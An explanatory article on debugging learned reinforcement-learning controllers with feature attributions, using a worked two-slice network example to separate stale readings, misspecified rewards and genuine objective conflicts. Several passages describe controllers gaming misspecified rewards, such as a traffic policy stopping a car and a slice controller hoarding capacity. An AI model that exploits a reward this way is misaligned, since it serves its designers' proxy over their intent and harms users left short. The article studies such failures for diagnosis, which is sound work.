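# Using feature attributions to debug learned controllers: telling stale observations, misspecified rewards and real conflicts between objectives apart

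## Learned controllers and three causes of the same symptom

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers use it for equipment that needs constant adjustment, such as mobile network cells, data centre cooling or factory compressors. The training produces a learned controller, a program that reads measurements, sets some quantity in response, and repeats this for as long as the system runs, normally without anyone approving each step.

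The pace of control varies widely. Ericsson (2023), the network equipment manufacturer, lists radio-network tasks for which engineers have proposed reinforcement learning. The control loops take a few milliseconds for choosing a signal's modulation and coding, several minutes for dividing a network among kinds of service, and up to a few hours for tilting antennas. Ericsson also describes a live trial of antenna tilting. Engineers first trained a controller in a network simulator, then had it adjust the tilts of 127 of 267 4G cells in a live network in small increments while it continued to learn from the results.

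When a conventional controller misbehaves, an engineer can read the rule that fired. A learned controller is usually a neural network, whose weights are hard for people to interpret. Engineers therefore compute feature attributions, numbers that indicate how much each measurement contributed to a decision, and try to infer from them what went wrong. This is difficult because faults in different places can produce the same behaviour. Three causes are especially easy to confuse: a measurement that no longer matches the system, a reward that encourages behaviour the designers did not want, and a set of objectives that no controller could have met together.

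### Observation, policy, reward and value

The state of a system at any moment is everything about it that affects what happens next. A controller rarely has access to the whole state. Instead it receives an observation, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines as partial information about the state. In practice the observation is a vector of measurements, and each entry (a queue length, a temperature, a pressure) is a feature. A partial observation can still be accurate, but if it is wrong, the controller can't detect this unless its designers gave it a way to, such as a time stamp on each reading.

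The policy is the function from observations to actions that runs in operation. A deterministic policy returns one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy returns a probability for each possible action. An action is whatever the controller may set, such as a valve position or a share of bandwidth.

During training, each action brings a reward, a single number that scores the immediate outcome. Designers often build it from several parts. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the reward as a weighted sum,

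R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action, each Rᵢ a component that encodes one aspect of the wanted behaviour, and wᵢ its weight. In a simulated moon landing, one of their test problems, the components include a payment for a successful landing, a penalty for crashing and charges for using the engines.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

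G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and near 1 the distant future matters almost as much as the present. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and the value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and value with a drone that provides network coverage. If the drone stays above a crowd on a low battery, it earns a high reward now but may fail its mission soon after. Flying off to recharge earns less immediately but can have the higher value.

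One consequence of this arrangement matters for debugging. Once training has ended and engineers have frozen the policy, the reward plays no further part in its decisions. A frozen policy maps observations to actions and nothing else. Whatever the designers got wrong in the reward survives only as a tendency in the policy's weights, and no entry in the observation corresponds to it. (A controller that keeps learning in operation, like the one in the antenna trial, still uses rewards, though only to adjust the policy for later decisions.)

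### What a feature attribution gives

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to one output of a model, relative to a reference. Suppose a controller opens a valve to 40 per cent on average and has just opened it to 70. An attribution divides the extra 30 percentage points among the features, say 25 to the pressure reading and 5 to the temperature. A negative number would mean the feature pushed the valve towards closing. The most familiar methods, a family called SHAP, estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of revealing the features. Researchers first used SHAP on classifiers, as Saulières notes, and later applied it to reinforcement learning.

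Engineers already use feature attributions on learned controllers. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025, hereafter "the compressed-air study") applies SHAP at three levels of detail to a controller for industrial air compressors.

Average attributions over many inputs show which features matter overall, scatter plots show how a feature's contribution changes with its value, and waterfall charts show how much each feature contributed to a single decision. The compressed-air study recommends waterfall charts for debugging and for examining unusual decisions.

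Interpreting an attribution requires knowing which output it refers to. *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (2026) examines a controller whose features include traffic and two kinds of queue, and it computes attributions for the estimated value, not the action. A positive attribution there means that the feature raised the estimated return, not that it made the controller allocate more capacity. *An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* (2025) also estimates Shapley values offline to find which features matter in decisions about network resources for vehicles.

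In either form, the number describes the model. A large attribution to a queue reading means that the output depended heavily on that reading. It does not show whether the queue was really that long or whether the policy should respond to queues in this way.

### Where each cause enters

Bista warns that one symptom, such as poor performance after deployment, can come from many layers of a system, and advises engineers to isolate the layer at fault before they change the algorithm. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly list several reasons an agent may fail to learn: missing state features, badly balanced objectives, too little exploration, a network too small for the task, and small differences between the training and evaluation environments. The three causes below are only some of the possible ones. They deserve separate treatment because each can produce a controller that works exactly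 as trained but still serves someone badly.

A stale observation is a reading that describes an earlier state of the system because it is delayed, frozen or misaligned in time with the other readings. The fault arises between the system and the controller's input, so the policy itself may be faultless. Bista describes a network controller that decides every second using telemetry that arrives two seconds late, so it always responds to a past situation. Bista also claims that in networks stale telemetry often causes more failures than the neural network's approximation errors, but offers no data, so the claim is best taken as a practitioner's judgement.

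Reward misspecification arises earlier, when designers write down a reward that doesn't capture what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. By this definition, doubling every reward does no harm because the ranking stays the same, but one small bonus in the wrong place can reverse a ranking that matters.

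Designers rarely misspecify a reward out of carelessness. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) points out that real tasks have many aims, often conflicting, and that designers fall back on a proxy that is easier to measure or optimise. In one of its traffic simulations, the proxy appears simply to reward fast traffic. Policies with small networks let a car merge onto the road, but those with larger networks stopped the car because that scored better. A more capable policy can therefore behave worse, so a misspecified reward will not necessarily show up as poor learning.

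A common form of the mistake is to reward a means to the goal. Spare capacity is useful to a network because demand may rise, so a designer may decide to reward it directly. The controller may then hoard, holding more of a shared resource than present or expected demand justifies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which even a slight reward for an intermediate goal makes it optimal for the agent to stay at that goal forever. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward once but commits the agent to a long stretch without any, so the small, steady reward is higher on average.

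Objectives conflict when the limits of the system leave no action that meets them all, so improving one worsens another. This can happen even when the readings are correct and the reward expresses exactly what the designers want. The reward weights then determine which objectives fall short, but no choice of weights can satisfy them all.

The three causes can overlap. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) mentions a sensor reading that stands in for a physical state as a typical proxy reward, so a bad sensor can corrupt the reward in training as well as the observation in operation. A real shortage can also coincide with reward weights that nobody would defend on reflection. In such cases, an engineer has to find both causes.

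Behaviour alone is a poor guide to its cause. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, trains agents on a grid with pits and varies only the reward for falling into one. At +20, ending in the nearest pit is the best policy, and the learning algorithm found it in all ten training runs. At +5, below the threshold of about 7.8 at which pits become worthwhile, agents also fell into pits, but only because training had not gone far enough. The +5 case was at first mistaken for a flaw in the reward. The error could be corrected because the grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, which is not possible for a live network.

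Telling the three causes apart matters because they need different repairs, made by different people. For a stale reading, whoever maintains the data pipeline restores the feed or corrects its time stamps, and the policy can stay as it is. A misspecified reward requires a new reward function and a retrained policy, which needs the same testing as any new policy. When objectives conflict, someone with authority over the service has to decide which objective gets lower priority, or pay for more capacity. The wrong repair can do harm. Retraining a sound policy because a sensor froze discards a tested controller and leaves the sensor frozen, and shifting the reward weights in an overloaded network only moves the shortage to another customer.

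### Two slices and 100 blocks

For example, suppose a mobile network has two slices, A and B. A slice is a share of the network reserved for one kind of service, such as low-latency or high-throughput traffic. A controller divides 100 resource blocks, which are units of radio capacity, between the slices. It always allocates all 100, and neither slice may hold more than 70, so each gets at least 30.

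The controller observes two numbers, the queues q_A and q_B of traffic waiting in each slice. The needs follow from the queues:

- A needs 20 + 2q_A blocks.
- B needs 10 + 2q_B blocks.

The reward is −0.4 for every block that A lacks and −0.3 for every block that B lacks, so the designers regard a shortage in A as somewhat worse. To keep the arithmetic short, the example scores each division by its immediate reward and ignores its effect on later queues. Training has produced what may be called the ordinary policy, which requests for A

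50 + 2(q_A − 10) − (q_B − 10)

blocks, within the limits of 30 and 70, and leaves the rest to B. When both queues stand at 10, A needs 40 blocks and B needs 30. The policy gives each of them 50, and nobody goes short. It is a good rule but not a perfect one. With q_A = 10 and q_B = 25, a division of 40 to 60 would serve both slices exactly, and the policy requests 35 for A.

The symptom is that B has a queue of 20 and needs 50 blocks but gets 30, while A holds 70. This can happen in three ways.

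**In History 1, the reading is stale.** A's queue was at 25 and has since drained to 5, but the controller still receives 25. The ordinary policy requests 50 + 2 × 15 − 10 = 70 blocks, but A needs 30.

**History 2, a reward for spare blocks.** A's queue is 5 and the controller receives 5. The designers wanted some headroom in A, so they added 0.4 to the reward for each spare block that A holds. Every block given to A now earns 0.4, whether it fills a shortage or lies idle, and taking it from B loses at most 0.3. The best-scoring policy therefore requests 70 blocks for A whatever the queues are, and training has produced that policy. Here, A's 40 spare blocks earn 16 and B's shortage subtracts 6, for a total of 10. An even split would leave no one short but score only 8. Without the bonus, the even split would score 0 and the 70–30 split −6, so the bonus has reversed the ranking.

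**History 3 is a real shortage.** A's queue is 25, and the controller receives 25. The ordinary policy requests 70 blocks, and A needs all of them. Together the slices need 120 blocks, but the network has only 100.

| | History 1 | History 2 | History 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_A as the controller receives it | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| q_A in the system | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Policy in use | ordinary | trained with the bonus | ordinary |
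| Blocks A needs | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Blocks B needs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Blocks A holds | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Blocks B lacks | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The three histories look the same to B's customers and to an operator who watches only the allocation and B's queue. The controller's log contains the same line in Histories 1 and 3, with queues of 25 and 20 as input and 70 blocks as output. The policy is also the same, so an attribution for that decision is identical in both. The line for History 2 shows a queue of 5 instead of 25, but only someone who already knows how many blocks a queue of 5 requires would find it suspicious.

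## How attributions are computed for a controller

The slice controller's log shows that the policy received queues of 25 and 20 and requested 70 blocks for A. To find how much A's queue contributed to the 70, an engineer has to know what the policy would have requested without that reading. A trained policy requires a value for every input, so an attribution method has to replace the reading with another value. The result depends on the replacement value and on which output the engineer examines.

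### The Shapley formula

The reference is the quiet state, with queues of 10 and 10, in which the ordinary policy gives each slice 50 blocks. The computation runs the policy on every mixture of observed and reference readings. The features that keep their observed values in a mixture form a coalition.

| Coalition | Input (q_A, q_B) | Blocks for A before the limits | Blocks for A within the limits of 30 and 70 |
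|---|---|---|---|
| neither queue | (10, 10) | 50 | 50 |
| q_A alone | (25, 10) | 80 | 70 |
| q_B alone | (10, 20) | 40 | 40 |
| both queues | (25, 20) | 70 | 70 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players achieves together. Here the features are the players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain feature i. There are n features in all, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C keep their observed values. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i when it joins C. The first is a weight, the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. Two features allow two orders, so each weight is ½. Before the limits, this gives:

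- q_A: ½ [(80 − 50) + (70 − 40)] = +30
- q_B: ½ [(40 − 50) + (70 − 80)] = −10

The base value is 50, and 50 + 30 − 10 = 70.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies together. The attributions add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known. Two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same amount. A feature that never makes a difference receives zero. The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their separate attributions. The results can be surprising. For example, in a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, all three have a Shapley value of one third, because any two of them make a majority.

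Within the limits, q_A alone yields 70 blocks instead of 80, and the attributions change:

- q_A: ½ [(70 − 50) + (70 − 40)] = +25
- q_B: ½ [(40 − 50) + (70 − 70)] = −5

The attributions still add up to 20. The one for A's queue falls by 5 because the limit cuts off part of its effect. The one for B's queue is halved because, when A's queue is long, B's queue only lowers the request from 80 to 70, which doesn't change the allocation. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but +30 and −10 describe the rule that training produced, while +25 and −5 describe the allocation that the network applied. Such limits often sit in ordinary code behind the neural network, so an engineer who gives a SHAP library only the neural network gets +30 and −10, and may not notice that the limit is missing.

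### Choosing the output

The slice controller sets a quantity, so its attributions are measured in blocks. Beechey and colleagues attribute the mean if a policy draws a continuous action at random around it, and the probability of each action if the policy chooses among separate actions. Attributing the actions' code numbers would make little sense, because if 1 means "switch a carrier on" and 3 means "switch it off", their average, 2, may stand for something unrelated.

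If a controller has several outputs, attributions also depend on which output, or combination of outputs, is being explained. The compressed-air study adds up the settings of all compressors and attributes the total. This shows which readings make the plant supply more air, but it can miss a reading that only shifts work from one compressor to another. In the slice controller, the blocks for A and B always add up to 100, so every attribution for the total would be zero.

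An engineer may also want to explain something other than the action. The framework of Beechey and colleagues, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), distinguishes three targets:

- Behaviour is the action, or the probability of an action.
- Outcome is the return that the policy obtains. Its attributions measure how the return changes if the policy lacks a feature in the state under study but has full information everywhere else.
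- Prediction is an estimate of the return, made by the controller's value function or by an observer. A feature can inform this estimate without affecting the action at all.

Their taxi example shows how much the three can differ. A taxi on a grid has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. It observes its own x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. It loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for a correct drop-off. In one state, the taxi drives south towards the waiting passenger. For behaviour, the passenger's location has by far the largest attribution. The destination has a slightly negative one, possibly because a taxi that knew only the destination would tend to drive there too early. The x and y coordinates matter about equally for behaviour, but x contributes more than y to the outcome. For prediction, the y coordinate and the passenger's location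 both lower the estimate, because the taxi has not yet reached the passenger's row or picked up the passenger.

It is easy to give a plausible but wrong explanation of attributions. Beechey and colleagues report that their 2023 paper accidentally swapped the x and y contributions in the taxi example, and that its discussion misrepresented them by considering only some of the coalitions.

In the slice example, the targets can be computed from the same four coalitions, with the limits in force. The outcome is the immediate reward under the real queues, and the prediction is the expected reward an accurate value function would compute from the readings it receives.

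| Target | At the reference | At the logged input | q_A | q_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, Histories 1 and 3 | 50 blocks | 70 blocks | +25 | −5 |
| Outcome, History 1 (stale reading) | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Outcome, History 3 (real shortage) | −8 | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| Prediction, Histories 1 and 3 | 0 | −6 | −3 | −3 |

Behaviour attributions show which readings led to an allocation, and an investigation usually starts with them. Outcome attributions show whether a reading helped or harmed the service. A's reading helped in History 3, because it moved blocks to the slice where a shortage does more harm, but it caused the whole loss in History 1. Outcome attributions therefore distinguish these two histories, which behaviour attributions cannot do. However, computing them requires the real queue, and an engineer who has that already knows that the reading was wrong. Scoring the outcome with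 the logged queue of 25 instead gives the figures for History 3.

Prediction attributions explain why the controller's expected reward is low or high in a given situation. Here the two queues receive equal attributions, since the expected reward is zero unless both are long. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading such results as explanations of what the controller did.

A prediction close to the average can also hide strong effects that cancel out. In another of their examples, an agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either or both. After each move the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 1 point if the dice then total at least 10. The predicted return for a 3 and a 6 is 0.67, close to the average of 0.66, but the 3 contributes −0.22 and the 6 contributes +0.23. Across all states, a die has a negative attribution exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

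Computing attributions for two targets can also help test an interpretation. In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found that some unopened squares with mines lowered the outcome, which suggested that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They then computed behaviour attributions for those squares, which supported this interpretation, but they stress that the outcome attributions alone had not established it.

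### The background set

Using a single reference input keeps the arithmetic short, but SHAP normally uses a background set of many. For each coalition of features, it fills in the missing features from each record in the set and averages the policy's outputs. The base value is then the policy's average output over the whole set.

The background set determines what the decision is compared with. Suppose the engineer replaces the quiet reference with records from a busy hour, when both queues average 20. Before the limits are applied, the base value rises to 60, and the attributions are +10 for A's queue and 0 for B's. The decision and the policy have not changed, but a queue of 25, unusual on a quiet night, is ordinary in a busy hour. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its background set. The records can also be faulty, for instance if a sensor froze during collection.

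If the output never varies, no background set will produce informative attributions. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One always took the same action, and its attributions were negligible. In such a case everything of interest is in the base value, and a hoarding policy like that of History 2 would show up there.

Correlated features cause a deeper problem. Suppose that A's and B's queues always rise and fall together, and that half the records in the background set are at (10, 10) and half are at (20, 20). The policy requests 50 blocks in the first situation and 60 in the second, so the base value is 55. An engineer wants to explain the request for 60. Two common ways of filling in a missing queue give B's contribution different signs.

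The marginal method draws the missing queue length from the whole background set, regardless of the known one. With q_A = 20 known, q_B is 10 half the time and 20 half the time, and the average output is 65. With q_B = 20 known, the average is 50. A's queue receives +10 and B's queue −5. This agrees with the policy's formula, in which B's queue always reduces A's share. But the computation runs the policy on (20, 10) and (10, 20), which never occur.

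The conditional method draws only from records that match the known reading. If q_A is 20, q_B must also be 20, and the output is 60. The same holds if q_B is the known queue, so each queue receives +2.5. B's attribution no longer measures the effect of q_B in the formula, but what can be inferred about the output from a reading of 20 in B's queue. Since a long queue in B always accompanies a long queue in A, that reading implies that A will get more.

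Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method. They argue that a policy's response to an impossible input cannot be interpreted, and that neural networks rarely ignore a feature completely. Qian and colleagues also use it, because crude masking can take the policy outside the states it has experienced. However, the conditional method can give a non-zero attribution to a feature that the policy never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. In debugging, this could send a technician to inspect a sensor that had no effect on the decision. The marginal method rules out that mistake, but it evaluates the policy in situations the policy has never encountered. It still seems the better starting point for tracing a decision to its inputs, as long as the engineer checks how many of the artificial inputs could really occur. Beechey and colleagues say that SHAP uses the marginal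 method. They criticise earlier work that attributed action probabilities without specifying the distribution behind the missing values, because readers cannot tell what such numbers mean.

### Readings from several moments

A single reading of a queue's length does not show whether the queue is growing. Designers therefore often give the controller the last few readings, add forecasts, or use a neural network with internal memory.

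Suppose the ordinary policy used the average of A's two latest readings and both were 25. Before the limits, each reading would receive +15, and an engineer looking for a dominant feature might overlook that A's queue accounts for 30 blocks. A player in the Shapley formula can be a group of numbers, so both readings can be treated as one player. This gives them a combined +30, though it no longer shows which moment mattered. Grouping also prevents the computation from replacing only the older reading with 10, which would give the policy a false jump from 10 to 25 in one step. A policy that reacts to growth would respond to that jump.

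Images contain so many inputs that they have to be reduced in some way. Qian and colleagues compress four successive game frames into 16 learned features and attribute the policy's decisions to those features. This makes the computation manageable, but a learned feature may mix several moments and places, so a large attribution no longer identifies a single measurement.

Internal memory makes attribution harder. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studied agents with a memory layer by altering only the current frame, which left intact whatever the agent had stored from earlier frames. A feature can therefore look unimportant in such a test because the agent remembers it from a moment ago.

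If forecasts are separate features, as in the compressed-air controller, SHAP gives each of them its own attribution, and an engineer can add them up. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) therefore somewhat overstate the problem in *SIA*, a tool for explaining network controllers, when they object that SHAP and the related method LIME treat all inputs as a static set and cannot separate the influence of current readings from that of predictions. However, SHAP does not represent one feature as a later value of another. SIA does this by turning each measurement into a short description, such as "throughput has increased, is high, and is forecast to drop", and scoring the current state and the forecast trend separately.

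### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Before the limits are applied, the ordinary policy's gradient is 2 blocks per unit of A's queue and −1 per unit of B's, whatever the queue lengths. Computing it requires no reference or background set. But the gradient only describes the effect of a small change from the current input, and an engineer usually wants to know how the policy arrived at its current output.

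Gradients and Shapley values differ most clearly at a limit. Suppose A's queue is 30 and B's is 20. The policy would request 80 blocks for A, but the limit reduces this to 70. Slightly changing either queue leaves the allocation at 70, so both gradients are zero, even though A gets the maximum because its queue is long. The Shapley values relative to (10, 10) are +25 for A's queue and −5 for B's.

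Perturbation methods make a large change to one part of the input and record how the output changes. For the same input, setting A's queue back to 10 lowers A's allocation from 70 to 40. Setting B's queue back to 10 leaves A's allocation at 70, so B's queue appears irrelevant. Its Shapley value is −5 because B's queue does reduce A's allocation in the coalition without q_A. However, single replacement correctly predicts that if someone corrected A's queue to 10 and left B's alone, the allocation would fall by 30 blocks, whereas the Shapley value of A's queue is only 25.

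Greydanus and colleagues developed their perturbation method because gradient maps of game-playing agents were hard to interpret. A gradient may point towards a change in the pixels that has no physical meaning. They instead blurred a small region of the screen, which makes the agent less certain about, say, where the ball is, and scored the region by

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π(I) stands for the policy network's raw action scores for the original frames and π(I′) for the scores after blurring. Squaring removes the sign, so the result shows that a region mattered but not in which direction. They made separate maps for the policy and for the value estimate, which correspond roughly to behaviour and prediction in SVERL. In Space Invaders, the policy's map highlighted an alien when the agent began to aim, and the value map highlighted it once the agent had fired and a reward was near.

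On a real controller, the choice of method may matter less than these examples suggest. The compressed-air study computed gradients at 800 random states and compared them with SHAP values. Both methods ranked system pressure first in all four configurations and agreed on most of the remaining rankings. They differed in the configuration with three compressors and three forecast values, where SHAP ranked one compressor's operating level above the nearest forecast, while the gradients ranked that forecast above all compressor levels. This may be because a feature with a small gradient can still have large SHAP values if it varies over a wide range, but the study does not test this explanation.

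### From one decision to the whole policy

The compressed-air controller's inputs are the tank pressure, one to five forecasts of air demand at five-second intervals, and the current level of each compressor. The researchers drew 1,024 random states as the background set and another 120 in which to explain the controller's decisions.

A waterfall chart for a single decision starts at the base value and adds the attributions one at a time until it reaches the output. For the slice controller, within the limits, the chart would rise from 50 to 75 with A's queue and fall to 70 with B's. For the compressor plant, it starts at the average of the summed settings. Because the background states are random, that average may not be typical of the factory. Some of the states may also combine pressures, demands and compressor levels that would never occur together in the plant.

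Scatter plots show whether a feature's effect is linear, levels off or reverses. The study also looked for such patterns without attributions, by fixing the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the controller increased output as demand rose. Output rose smoothly with one compressor, but with three it jumped wherever the controller brought in another machine. Near such a jump, a tiny change in the forecast can greatly change both the decision and its waterfall chart. The study also proposes computing SHAP values at every step of an artificial rise or fall in pressure or demand, to show how each feature's importance changes along the way.

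A global average has to use the sizes of the attributions and ignore their signs. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for behaviour and prediction, a feature's signed attributions average exactly zero over the states that the policy visits, because they measure deviations from an average over those same states. In the example with correlated queues, the conditional method gives each queue +2.5 at (20, 20) and −2.5 at (10, 10). The average size is 2.5, but it does not show direction. A global average also hides rare events. A sensor that ruins one decision in a thousand hardly changes a global ranking, so global charts are better suited to reviewing a policy than to investigating an incident.

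After five rounds of training, the global feature ranking for a compressor controller had the level of one compressor first, ahead of pressure and demand, and differed markedly from the ranking for the finished controller. The researchers conclude that explanations are informative only if the policy is reasonably good. That is true for learning how the task should be done, but it is too strict for debugging. The odd ranking described the poor policy correctly and would have given an engineer good reason to doubt the training.

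### What an explanation costs

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. With two queues as features, there are four coalitions, and with the nine features of the largest compressor configuration, there are 512. Using 1,024 background states, an exact computation for that configuration would run the policy 524,288 times per decision. Thirty features would give more than a billion coalitions, so SHAP libraries sample coalitions or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

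*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a method that spreads the computation over many decisions. It trains one neural network to estimate the output for each coalition of features and another to estimate the Shapley values. A single pass through the second network then explains a decision. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. A variant that replaces the first network with single random samples halved the training time and avoided passing on that network's errors.

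Beechey and Şimşek also trained the method on versions with 24, 30 and 36 features. Training settled after roughly the same number of updates for all three, about 1.1 to 1.3 million for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second. No exact values exist at this size to check the explanations against, so stable training does not prove that they are accurate. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the computation needed grew with the number of states but hardly with the number of features. A network controller with continuous readings has no fixed number of states, and Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as an open difficulty. Controllers that keep learning are also difficult to explain, because the explanations can lag behind the policy. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates per policy update, their errors jumped as the policy improved. With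 ten or fifty updates, the errors stayed fairly low.

Jabbari and colleagues report that, for network controllers, SHAP took about 141 milliseconds per explanation and LIME, which also probes the model with many altered copies of the input, took about 159. SIA needed about 0.65 milliseconds, because it looks up statistics from past decisions instead of running the policy again. But its scores are not Shapley values and do not add up to the output in the same way. Whether SIA's speed makes up for this depends on the use. Speed matters for a controller that chooses a signal's modulation every few milliseconds, because it makes dozens of decisions in the time SHAP takes to produce one explanation. It matters less for a controller that divides a network into slices every few minutes, and less still after an incident, when SHAP can process 10,000 logged decisions in less than 24 minutes.

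## Finding a stale or faulty observation

The stale reading in History 1 is only one example of how a measurement can go wrong before it reaches the controller.

A delay is constant if every reading arrives the same number of steps late, and random if the lag varies. A frozen sensor keeps repeating one value. If a reading goes missing, software often fills the gap with a default, such as zero or a long-run average. A biased sensor is wrong by some amount, and engineers call the error drift if it changes slowly. Inputs are misaligned in time if each was correct when it was measured, but the controller combines readings from different moments as if they were simultaneous.

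Suppose A's queue has grown from 10 to 15, 20 and now 25 over the last three steps, while B's queue stands at 20. A now needs 70 blocks. The attributions below are relative to the quiet state of (10, 10), before the limits of 30 and 70 are applied.

| Fault in A's reading | q_A as received | Blocks allocated to A | Attribution to q_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 70 | +30 |
| constant delay of two steps | 15 | 50 | +10 |
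| random delay of up to two steps | 25, 20 or 15 | 70, 60 or 50 | +30, +20 or +10 |
| frozen three steps ago | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| missing, filled with 0 | 0 | 30 | −20 |
| missing, filled with the average of 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| bias of −3 | 22 | 64 | +24 |

The attribution is calculated from the sensor's reading, whether or not that reading is correct. The sensor that froze at 10 leaves A 30 blocks short, but its attribution is zero. B's healthy sensor has an attribution of −10, so an engineer who ranked the features by the size of their attributions would inspect B's sensor first. Filling gaps with the average hides missing data in the same way, because a feature at its average appears to contribute nothing.

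Checking the raw data is therefore a better starting point. Time stamps reveal a delay, a long run of identical values suggests a frozen sensor, and flagging every filled gap takes almost no effort. Bias is harder to see, because a biased reading still moves up and down as it should, but comparing it with a second sensor sometimes helps. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran in two real facilities. When a single chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the common pipe. Plotting one temperature against the other showed that the sensors disagreed, and that the disagreement jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors.

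Statistical tests can also identify faulty features if healthy data are available. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) notes that two standard tests, applied to each observation feature separately, could cleanly identify the affected features in its three observation faults, including a swap of two features and an offset in one.

### Known delays and past actions

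A delay need not be a fault. If the lag is constant and the designers know it, they can train the controller to allow for it. At step t the controller has a reading from Δ steps ago, and it also knows what it has done since. Together these form the augmented state:

x_t = (s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ+1}, …, a_{t−1})

The old state and the actions taken since then, together with a model of the system, determine a probability distribution over the current state, called the belief. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) explains that standard learning algorithms can treat the augmented problem as one without delay, and that an optimal policy for the augmented problem is also optimal for the delayed system.

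The drawback is the large number of augmented states. The slice controller can choose among 41 whole-number allocations, from 30 to 70 blocks for A, so with a delay of three steps, 68,921 different action sequences could follow each reading. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of augmented states by merging those that lead to the same belief. If the system is deterministic, there are no more merged states than original ones.

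Leaving out the past actions can greatly reduce an agent's performance even when the delay is short. In the simplest task of *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), actions took effect one step late. An agent that used only the delayed observations performed almost randomly, while one that also had the augmented information learned the task.

Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, describes two alternatives to the augmented state. A memoryless controller ignores the delay and uses only the last reading, which sometimes works well. A model-based controller first predicts the state in which its action will take effect. Liotet also proves that a longer delay lowers the best return any policy can achieve, so some of the loss remains even after perfect training. Holding some spare capacity can be a reasonable response.

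Past actions that are part of the input receive attributions too, and these are easy to misread. Suppose, for this example only, that A's reading is one step old. A's queue stays level when A holds 50 blocks and shrinks by one for every two blocks above that. The policy estimates the current queue from the old reading and the last allocation, and then applies the ordinary rule:

request = 50 + 2(q_A − 10) − (last allocation − 50) − (q_B − 10)

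The old reading is 25, A has held 70 blocks since then, and B's queue is 20. The extra 20 blocks should have drained 10 units, leaving a queue of 15, so the policy requests 50 blocks. Relative to a quiet state with a last allocation of 50, the attributions are +30 for the old reading, −20 for the last allocation and −10 for B's queue.

The −20 corrects for an outdated reading, though an engineer might take it to mean that the policy avoids repeating its last allocation. Treating the old reading and the last allocation as one player makes the correction clearer, because together they receive +10, exactly the effect of estimating the queue at 15 instead of 10.

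The correction only works for the delay the policy was trained on. If the delay grows to three steps and A has held 70 blocks throughout, A's queue has already emptied, but the policy still calculates with 15 and the attributions remain +30, −20 and −10.

When delays are random, readings can also arrive together or out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes when a state is generated, observed and used. In the paper's example, the state from step 3 arrives at step 4, but the state from step 2 doesn't arrive until step 5. The agent has to process states in order, so at step 4 it still relies on the state from step 1.

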